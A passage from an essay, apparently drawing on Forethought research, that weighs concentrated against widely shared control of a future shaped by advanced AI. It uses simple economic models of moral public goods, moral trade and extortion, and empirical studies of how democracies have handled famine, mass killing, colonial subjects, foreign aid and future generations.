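A noble still won't give money away. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does him, but he cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving a peasant a dollar is worth only a cent to him. If a tax takes a dollar from each of the 1,000 nobles, however, the peasants receive $1,000, which is worth $10 to him and costs him $1. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, and would keep voting to raise it until the peasants as a group had as much income as the nobles. If each peasant earned 1 before the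 tax, each would then have 5.5, and each noble would have 5,500 instead of 10,000.

Christiano calls a cause like this a moral public good, meaning that many people want it for moral reasons but none wants it enough to pay for it alone.

Some real people resemble the nobles. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about hypothetical cases in which they could donate to a cause, support government action, or both. Most chose a combination. According to *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from AAEA, an association of agricultural economists, 10 to 25 per cent of Americans approve of public action on a cause but wouldn't donate to it. Lusk gives the example of someone who worries about hens and can buy cage-free eggs or vote to ban cages. A shopper who buys the cheapest eggs and votes for the ban may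 be consistent, because her own shopping affects very few hens. But she may also like feeling generous when a single vote is unlikely to cost her anything.

The kingdom example may also overstate how altruistic people are. If citizens of rich countries wanted to end poverty abroad and were only waiting for others to pay too, their governments would have a strong reason to sign a binding treaty on aid, as they did on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Instead, they have an unenforced aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, which most of them miss.

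### Forethought's model with three kinds of goods

Forethought applies the same reasoning to a future in which people can buy things that never stop satisfying them. Basics, such as food and shelter, add less satisfaction the more someone already has. Idiosyncratic goods, such as simulations of oneself, are valuable only to the person who buys them. Consensus goods, such as new civilisations full of happy people, are valuable to everyone, whoever pays. If x is what a person spends on basics, y what he spends on idiosyncratic goods, and g what everyone together spends on the consensus good, his satisfaction is:

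u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

An extra dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x) to utility, where x is the amount already spent on them. An extra dollar of idiosyncratic goods always adds 0.025, and an extra dollar of the consensus good always adds 5 × 10⁻¹², which is 5 billion times less. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

This is the ruler described earlier, who spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations of himself. He stops at $400 because √x is then 20, and another dollar of basics adds only 0.025 to it.

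If 10 billion people split the money equally, each has $10,000. If they act separately, each faces the same choice as the ruler and spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on idiosyncratic goods and nothing on the consensus good.

If they all agree to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the consensus good. This adds 0.05 to his satisfaction (10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹²), twice as much as a dollar of idiosyncratic goods would. He therefore stops buying idiosyncratic goods and spends only $100 on basics, the point at which another dollar of them would add 0.05. The remaining $99 trillion goes to the consensus good.

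| Who decides | Basics | Idiosyncratic goods | Consensus good | Satisfaction of each decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sole ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

In the model, coordination makes everyone about twice as satisfied, even though nobody becomes less selfish. But a sole ruler in this model would have no reason to share his power, because his satisfaction would fall from 2.5 trillion to 505.

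The result also requires enough people. If only 4 billion shared the money and each contributed a dollar, this would add 0.02 to a person's satisfaction, less than they would get from spending a dollar on idiosyncratic goods, so they would spend nothing on the consensus good however well they coordinated. Forethought thinks people might value idiosyncratic goods thousands or millions of times as much as consensus goods, and possibly billions of times. If the ratio is a thousand, a few thousand equally powerful people would be enough, so an oligarchy might do almost as well as a democracy. But at that ratio, anyone who owned more than a thousandth of the world's resources would lose from a proportional tax and have a reason to block it.

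### If people want different things

Because the numbers in the model are invented and nobody knows what people will want when they are vastly richer, Forethought also tried other assumptions. If people give a fixed share of their money to good causes, as they roughly do now, neither sharing power nor coordination makes any difference. If the share is 2 per cent, $2 trillion of the $100 trillion goes to good causes whether one person owns the money or 10 billion do.

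Suppose instead that nobody wants simulations of himself, and that each person's satisfaction is √x + 0.000001g, where x is the dollars he keeps and g is the total dollars given to the consensus good. A ruler with $100 trillion would keep $250 billion and give away the other 99.75 per cent. If 1,000 people each had $100 billion and acted separately, they would give nothing, because each would want to keep his first $250 billion. If they coordinated, each would keep only $250,000, and almost the whole $100 trillion would go to the consensus good. Forethought found the same ranking of these three cases for a class of formulas in which selfish satisfaction levels off gradually. Dividing power among people who can't coordinate can therefore be worse than leaving it with one ruler.

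A ruler might even do better than people who coordinate if selfish wants stop abruptly at some level of spending. Suppose $100 trillion is available, and each person wants only $5,000 of comforts but won't contribute to the consensus good until he has them, even if everyone else contributes. A ruler would spend $5,000 on himself and give away the rest. Ten billion people would first spend $50 trillion on their own comforts, leaving only half the money for the consensus good. But the ruler can give more only because he leaves everyone else without comforts, and that loss should count against him if those people matter.

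### Getting people to pay

Once a consensus good exists, everyone who values it benefits, including people who paid nothing. Each person would therefore most like to free-ride, letting everyone else pay while he buys simulations of himself.

Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts could get people to fund goods they all value. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. If the contract needs every signature, one stubborn or confused person can ruin it. If it needs only 90 per cent, each person may hope that enough others will sign. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who could each sign up to pay $1 towards a consensus good, and who valued each dollar spent on it at one cent. If 900 signed, the result would be worth $9 to each person, but the chance of 900 signing was only about 33 per cent. With 100 million people, a contract that cost each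 signer $1 and was worth $900 to them had a 0.001 per cent chance of success.

In this model, everyone decides once, at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. Real people could talk, watch one another and try again, and Forethought has spent less time on contracts with several rounds. But advanced technology could create new problems. Someone who expected a contract for everyone who cares about happy civilisations might alter his mind so that he stopped caring and left the others to contribute, and if everyone did this, nobody would contribute.

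Forethought therefore prefers to fund consensus goods through taxes, under one government or a small number of them, with citizens sharing power widely and voting for the goods they want. A world of millions of independent states might share power just as widely but have no way to make anyone contribute to these goods. Social pressure could help in groups of hundreds or thousands, but probably not among billions.

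Researchers at Forethought think that even a dictator might fund consensus goods if he believed that huge numbers of distant beings, whom he could never contact, made decisions much as he did. His choice to fund these goods would then be evidence that the others were funding them too, and he might act on that evidence if he thought it was a good reason to. He would benefit by his own values, because he would value the happy civilisations the others created but not their simulations of themselves.

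### When the shared goal is worthless or cruel

Coordination helps people achieve the goals they share, which may not be good. Forethought mentions people who agree to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which might have no value, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than everyone spending the money on themselves. If the wish to create a hell were weak but very common, people could coordinate to fund one, just as they could to fund happy civilisations. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

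People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. For a nationalist who cares 100 times as much about his nation as about the consensus good, an agreement with 1 billion compatriots would be worth 10 times as much as one with 10 billion people around the world. So if people become good at coordinating, their selfishness may matter less, and which goals they share may matter more.

### Trading between moral views

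People with different goals can also help each other by trading. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better.

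Even people with directly opposed goals can benefit from trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. If each believed that their own campaign used money twice as well as the other, each would value the two political gifts together at $500 for their own side. Each should still prefer to have the $2,000 go to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

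Such deals already happen on a small scale. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected part of the Amazon. More than 140 similar deals have followed. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election about trades between supporters of opposing parties, and between people on opposite sides of the abortion debate. Large majorities were open to such trades, but people with stronger views were less willing. Pelc had expected this, because someone with strong views gives up more in such a deal than a randomly chosen partner with weaker views. The main practical worry, especially among people with strong views, was whether they could trust the other side. The paper is an early draft, and what people said they would accept may differ from what they would do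 with their own money. The results also suggest that fanatics would be among the hardest people to trade with, although deals with them might prevent the most harm.

Trade could achieve far more if people were dividing up galaxies. Most people might be satisfied with a wonderful society in the Milky Way, while a few might want as much happiness as possible everywhere. Forethought suggests that the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, a minority that cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if this cost little.

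This gives a reason to share power even if most people never reach the right moral view, because only someone with resources to offer can bargain for what that view recommends. If 1 person in 1,000 would reach the right view and act on it, a single ruler chosen at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being such a person. The chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one is about 1 per cent for ten rulers, 63 per cent for 1,000, and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. The chances would be lower for a real ruling group, since its members often choose colleagues who think as they do.

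Trade achieves much less between people with linear preferences, who always want more. Suppose one person cares only about pleasure, another only about freedom, and each owns a galaxy. Even if they could design a society that was almost perfect by both standards and build it in both galaxies, each would only double what they had. A hundredfold gain would require a society that was nearly ideal by a hundred standards at once. Similar views can be especially hard to combine, since two people who want to fill space with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If the right view is linear and its supporters start with 1 per cent of the resources, trade may not raise the future's value much above 1 per cent of what is possible. Moral public goods are more promising here, but only if most people care at least a little about what the right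 view recommends.

### Threats, extortion and bans

When people can bargain, they can also threaten. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her part of his galaxy. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will think the world would have been better if Alice had held no power.

Ordinary trade can gradually turn into extortion. Ord points out that if Paul agrees to give up meat in a trade with Victoria, she can't be sure he wouldn't have given it up anyway, and even Paul may not know. Someone could exploit this uncertainty by starting to do harm, or pretending to plan it, so that others would pay him to stop. Superintelligent AI might enforce contracts so reliably that strangers could trust each other, but the same technology could make threats more believable.

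Even a few carried-out threats could ruin the future if bad things count for much more than good ones. Suppose 1 per cent of resources went to causing suffering, and each unit of suffering cancelled out 50 units of happiness. If people used everything else perfectly, the future would be worth 0.49 (0.99 − 0.50), just below the 0.5 needed to count as mostly great. People with good values are probably less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept laws against threats. A sole ruler would have no rivals on Earth to threaten him, which is an advantage of concentrated power.

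Majority rule could also lead most people to ban something that they don't care about but a minority values enormously, such as creating very strange and blissful minds in galaxies that nobody else wants. Taxes for consensus goods require a government strong enough to overrule minorities, but moral trade requires minorities to keep resources and the freedom to use them. A constitution could limit both taxes and bans, but people would have to agree on it before they knew which unusual views would turn out to be right.

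The timing of the bargain could matter too. If people divided up space today, many might be content with a long, rich and safe life, and leave the distant galaxies to others. Once they were rich, they might care mainly about wants that can never be fully satisfied, and so demand far more.

### Whether one ruler is a gamble worth taking

A single ruler's values may be far from the human average, while the combined values of a large population are likely to be closer to it. The table compares three arrangements, assuming that people either use resources well or waste them, and that nobody trades.

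| Who decides | Resources used well if 10% of people have good values | Resources used well if 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen ruler | 10% chance of everything, otherwise nothing | 60% chance of everything, otherwise nothing |
| Everyone, each with an equal share | 10% | 60% |
| The majority, for all resources | nothing | everything |

If value is proportional to the resources used well, a 10 per cent chance of controlling all resources is worth as much as certain control of 10 per cent. The greater risk in choosing one ruler at random is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer giving everyone an equal share. Majority rule is better than both if most people have good values, and worse if few do.

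The case for equal shares is much stronger on moral views in which value soon reaches a ceiling. If using a tenth of the galaxies well is enough for a near-best future, equal shares achieve one in both columns, while a ruler chosen at random fails 90 per cent of the time in one column and 40 per cent in the other. Someone who is unsure which moral view is right also has a reason to divide resources, because some views can be satisfied with only a small share.

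The comparison changes if some people would do harm. Suppose 1 in 1,000 would use their resources for torture. With equal shares and no laws, about 20 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would contain torture. A ruler chosen at random would probably create none, but there would be a 0.1 per cent chance of torture in all 20 billion. If twice as much torture is always twice as bad, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. On some views, bad things count separately from good ones, and a single star system of misery is almost as bad as misery everywhere. A random ruler is better on these views. People who give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome should prefer equal shares.

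Equal shares don't have to mean that everyone can do as they like. If 999 in 1,000 people opposed torture, they could ban it everywhere, provided they could enforce the ban. The majority's power to ban things could also stop a minority from creating something wonderful, but in this case it would prevent a catastrophe that people couldn't rule out by relying on trade or luck.

Someone who seized sole power would probably have worse values than a person picked at random, because dark traits make people more willing to seize it. If only 5 per cent of such people would use resources well, compared with 10 per cent of everyone, equal shares would be better even on a linear view, where value rises in proportion to the resources used well.

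Someone who is certain that his own values are right may still want to risk trying to take control himself. Forethought replies that this would achieve very little for almost anyone. A person with a billionth of the world's power who spent his life increasing it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future, by his own standards, by about one part in a million. If reflection would lead many other people to similar values, he could probably do more good by helping humanity survive or make better decisions. People with opposite values can be just as certain that they are right, and if they all tried to take control, they would fight instead of trading.

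## How broad publics and democracies have used power

The case for sharing power widely has so far rested mostly on models. No broad public has controlled the world, but electorates have governed countries for about two centuries, and some of those countries ruled large parts of the world. These electorates have treated people who could vote very differently from people who could not.

### Famine

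*Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen 1999) claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A government can easily prevent famine by paying hungry people to do public works so that they can buy food, and it has a strong reason to do this if it faces elections and critical newspapers. India's last major famine was in 1943, under British rule. China's government kept the policies behind the Great Leap Forward famine for three years because no opposition party or newspaper could attack them.

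Sen's claim is probably too strong. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) covers 35 fatal famines in developing countries between 1972 and 2000, nine of them in democracies. Those nine killed about 43,000 people each on average, compared with about 82,000 for the others. In the Indian state of Bihar, official figures imply about 50,000 extra deaths in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967, though the data are poor. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, and most of the food that eventually arrived came from the United States.

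Plümper and Neumayer point out that people who aren't hungry have to pay for famine relief through taxes or higher food prices, so a government that wants votes may do little if the hungry are a small minority. In their data, deaths fell when more food aid was available and a larger share of the population was affected, and this combined effect was about four times as strong in democracies.

Researchers at the World Peace Foundation classified 22 African famines since independence. Thirteen occurred in closed autocracies, eight in autocracies that held unfree elections, and one in an electoral democracy. None occurred in a liberal democracy, but Africa has had few of these. If liberal democracies made up 5 per cent of the years studied, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 22 famines occurred in one, even if the type of government made no difference (0.95²² ≈ 0.32).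 The famine in an electoral democracy occurred in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency, among minorities with little influence on the federal government. Publicity doesn't always help such people. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* describes the hunger in Bihar as well publicised, and attributes the government's inaction to the victims' small numbers and little political influence.

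### Mass killing

Rummel, in *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, argues that governments are most likely to murder people when nobody can restrain them. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, tested this on 163 mass killings in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998. The most democratic quarter of their sample accounted for 0.1 per cent of the deaths. But five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany accounted for 71 per cent, so the totals depend heavily on a few regimes.

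Partial democracy didn't clearly reduce mass killings, which were most frequent at intermediate levels of democracy. After taking income into account, a lower risk showed up only in countries that had a perfect democracy score for a whole decade. Their chance of a mass killing in a given decade was about 11 percentage points lower, and the average for the whole sample was 17 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as a mass killing. *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87* (Wayman and Tago, 2010) found that regime type generally predicted democide, Rummel's broad category of murder by governments, but not the narrower category of attempts to destroy an ethnic or political group. Easterly and colleagues exclude deaths in international wars, so their figures omit the civilians killed when Britain and the United States bombed German and Japanese cities. Elected governments have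 also killed their own citizens. In 1989 and 1990, Sri Lanka's government used death squads against a Marxist uprising and killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people.

### Health and income

Some of the best evidence that voting rights matter comes from places where people gained them. American states gave women the vote at different times, so Grant Miller (2008) could compare outcomes before and after. Within about a year, local spending on public health rose by roughly a third, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) compared babies born to the same African mothers before and after their countries became democratic. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 per cent.

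Democracy's effect on economic growth is less certain. Lee Kuan Yew argued that authoritarian governments are better at developing a country, and Singapore, South Korea and China all grew quickly under such governments. Sen answers that Botswana, a democracy, had one of the best growth records in the world, and that a few chosen examples can't establish a general rule. In 1999 he thought it very plausible that democracy had no clear effect on growth in either direction.

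Later research is more favourable to democracy. Countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, and might have recovered anyway. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for this in 2019 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years, a modest gain of about 0.7 per cent a year. Autocrats may also exaggerate their success. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so reported growth of 5 per cent would really be about 3.7 per cent.

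### How much depends on a single leader

A leader's effect on the economy is hard to measure because economic crises often bring leaders down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth would vary about as much as the changes around any other year, but their variance was 31 per cent higher.

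The researchers used this extra variance to estimate how much leaders matter. Let J be the variance of these changes relative to normal, σ the usual yearly variation in growth, and T the number of years on each side of the death. If each leader's ability is unrelated to the previous leader's, the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in ability is:

effect = √((J − 1) × σ² ÷ T)

The effect is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, with J at 1.312, σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5. For autocrats, J was 1.621, which gives about 2.1 points, and the effect was especially strong where there were no political parties or no legislature. There was no detectable effect in democracies.

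Growth rose after some leaders died and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. Some individual changes were large. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after his death. How long a leader had ruled did not predict whether growth would improve after he died, so these data give no evidence that rulers manage the economy worse the longer they stay.

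This suggests that an autocracy is a gamble on one person's ability. Admirers of "benevolent autocrats" such as Lee and Deng Xiaoping think the gamble is sometimes worth taking. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) disputes both that autocracy is the bigger gamble and that such rulers deserve the credit they receive. It estimates that leaders' effects vary at least as much in democracies as in autocracies, and that the average growth rate under a leader is weak evidence of what the leader contributed.

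Luck could make an autocrat look benevolent. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, average growth over a ten-year reign will have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points (6 ÷ √10). Among 100 equally able autocrats, the luckiest would typically exceed the average by nearly 5 points a year, and would probably be credited with an economic miracle.

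How much leaders affect growth is still disputed, but the doubt about famous successes is justified. Growth is also a better measure of a ruler's competence than of his values, since he can make a country rich while torturing his opponents.

### Subjects and slaves

In most of the massacres by democracies that Easterly and colleagues recorded, the victims had no vote. Many were colonial subjects, and others were indigenous people in countries such as the United States and Australia. This helps explain why democracy was correlated with more frequent mass killing in the nineteenth century (0.42), when the more democratic countries were conquering colonies, but with slightly less frequent mass killing in the twentieth (−0.16).

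In 1943, Britain had a parliament, a free press and nearly universal adult suffrage, but about 3 million people died in a famine in Bengal, which it ruled. Officials in India repeatedly asked for grain. The war cabinet in London, whose members did not depend on Bengali votes, sent much less than they wanted, citing a shortage of ships. After independence, India was still very poor and had severe droughts, but it never had another famine on that scale. The comparison is imperfect because of the war, but it fits the theory that governments look after people who can remove them.

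Extending the vote to more white men in the United States did not protect enslaved people or Native Americans. By about 1840 nearly all white men could vote, but the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slave states extra power. In 1830 the House voted, by 102 to 97, to remove Native Americans from their land in the south-east, and thousands died on the forced marches that followed.

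### Foreigners, later generations and animals

Rich democracies still spend little on people outside their borders. In 2024 the main donor countries gave $212 billion in aid, or 0.33 per cent of their national income, and only four reached the 0.7 per cent target. Britain put that target into law in 2015, but the government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021. About two-thirds of the public approved of the cut in a YouGov poll.

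Future generations cannot vote either. US federal debt held by the public rose from about a third of GDP in 2000 to about 100 per cent in 2025. This isn't necessarily unfair to later generations, who may be richer and will inherit some of what the money paid for. Climate change is a clearer case, because people now benefit from burning fossil fuels while much of the damage comes later. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change (Andre et al. 2024), but voters have been less willing when an actual tax was on the ballot.

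| Vote | Who stood to benefit | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 1959, votes for women | women | 33% |
| Switzerland 1971, votes for women | women | 66% |
| France 1961, self-determination for Algeria | Algerians | 75% |
| Washington State 2016, carbon tax | mainly later generations | 41% |
| Washington State 2018, carbon fee | mainly later generations | 43% |
| Washington State 2024, keeping a limit on emissions | mainly later generations | 62% |
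| California 2018, more space for farm animals | farm animals | 63% |
| Switzerland 2022, ending factory farming | farm animals | 37% |

The two votes on animals suggest that most people will accept slightly more expensive eggs and pork to reduce cruelty, but not a complete change in farming. California's voters did more for hens than its shoppers had, though the law left factory farming in place.

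Leaders sometimes supported reforms before the public did. The Swiss government and parliament supported giving women the vote in 1959, but male voters rejected it. In France, parliament abolished the death penalty in 1981 although most of the public wanted to keep it. Washington State's legislature passed the limit on emissions in 2021 after voters had twice rejected a charge on carbon, and voters later chose to keep the limit.

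In other cases, the public called for change before the government acted. Nearly 400,000 people in Britain, most of whom could not vote, signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, but Parliament did not ban it until 1807. Campaigners in California put the animal welfare law on the ballot themselves. The French vote on Algeria is harder to classify, since President de Gaulle proposed it after six years of war had made keeping the colony a heavy burden.

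Neither elites nor the public have reliably led. Small groups usually started the campaigns, and they needed a way to reach either the legislature or the voters. This is a practical argument for broad control with many ways to propose changes, because reformers who failed to persuade one group could try another, while under a single ruler they would have no one else to persuade.

### What people say they want

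Surveys give some idea of what a broad public might do with the long-term future. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked Americans to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Only about 23 per cent thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was larger than the difference between the first and second. When the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and much better future, 77 per cent thought so. Most people therefore seem to value a great future when they think about it, but they don't usually do so without prompting.

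People also seem to care less about those who will live later. Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) surveyed 3,000 American households about programmes that save lives. The median respondent thought saving one person today was as good as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 people in a century. If the rate for a century held for a thousand years, one life today would outweigh about 30 million billion lives then (45¹⁰), which almost nobody would accept. But Shane Frederick (2003) showed that the answers depend greatly on how researchers ask the question, and that with some wordings most people value present and future lives equally.

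People express more concern for foreigners in surveys than their governments show in their budgets. Adrien Fabre and colleagues (2025) found that about three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported a global climate scheme that would redistribute money to poorer countries, even though the typical person in their own country would lose money. People favor humans over animals much more strongly than they favor compatriots over foreigners. In experiments by Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021), almost all adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs, while children often chose the dogs.

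Opinions about digital minds are divided. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 38 per cent of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. A ban would prevent these minds from suffering, but also keep happy ones from existing. Sentient AI may not exist yet, and people might change their views if they worked with it every day or profited from it.

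### Whether voters know enough

A long-standing objection to broad control is that most voters know very little about politics. By one well-known estimate, a vote in the 2008 American presidential election had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, so voters had almost no practical reason to study the candidates. In a 2010 poll, the median American thought that foreign aid took 25 per cent of the federal budget and ought to take 10 per cent. It actually took about 1 per cent, so many voters who wanted to cut aid favoured a level about ten times what the government was spending.

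A related objection is that people vote to express themselves. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in 1993 that a person who almost certainly won't change the result can vote for whatever feels good, as a fan cheers for a team. Such a voter gives up almost nothing by supporting kindness, which can help those without a vote, but also gives up almost nothing by supporting revenge. Timothy Feddersen and colleagues (2009) found experimental evidence that morally better options do better in large elections than in small ones, where voters are more likely to affect their own earnings.

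One reply to the objection about ignorance is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which shows how even poorly informed voters could make excellent decisions together. Suppose each voter has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently. A majority of 101 voters will then be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

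The theorem also applies when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 1,001 will almost always be wrong. The theorem also assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but mistakes about foreign aid are not independent, because most people overestimate its size. White American voters in 1830 shared a prejudice about Native Americans, so adding more of them would not have helped. The theorem gives good reason to trust a broad public on questions where voters suffer from their own mistakes, and much less reason where only others do.

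Better discussion could correct some shared mistakes. Sen argues that democracy helps people form their values by letting them learn from one another. In the Indian state of Kerala, birth rates fell below China's without coercion, which he credits to public debate and women's high literacy. Citizens' assemblies try to do something similar with a randomly chosen group. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence on abortion over several weekends and recommended legalising it. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed. The same assembly discussed climate change, and 80 per cent of its members said they would pay higher taxes on high-emission activities.

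An assembly can also appoint members to speak for people who don't exist yet. In a Japanese experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017), groups of three chose between keeping more money for themselves and leaving more for later groups. When no one represented the later groups, 28 per cent of groups chose the more generous option. When one member was assigned to speak for them, 60 per cent did. The sums were small, but appointing members to represent foreigners, animals or digital minds might help them too. Voters would have to agree to this first, and they could still ignore the assembly's recommendations.

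### Whether broad control would last

Broad control can improve the long-term future only if it survives until people decide how to use it. The V-Dem Institute, which rates countries' political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered them. About 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. Forethought observes that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. This pretence shows how popular the idea of democracy has become, but also that a country can keep holding elections that no longer decide who rules.

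Some of the benefits of democracy should continue even if AI makes people's work unnecessary, as long as elections still decide who controls the government. When American women gained the vote, health spending rose within about a year, although their work had not suddenly become more valuable. Governments have fed famine victims because they vote, even though the victims had often already lost their jobs or crops. Democracy's effect on economic growth is less likely to last, since Acemoglu and colleagues think it comes partly from better schooling and health, which would matter less to an economy that no longer needed workers.

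People who can't vote have usually depended on campaigners and on the goodwill of voters or leaders. They could still do so in an automated economy, but they would lose one way of gaining the vote themselves. Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century mainly to prevent revolutions. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) support this with data from 1820 to 1938, which show that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions broke out elsewhere in Europe. Several countries also gave women the vote after relying on their work in the First World War. If a government needed neither workers nor soldiers and had no reason to fear a revolt, citizens could still use the votes they had but would find it very hard to win back any they lost.
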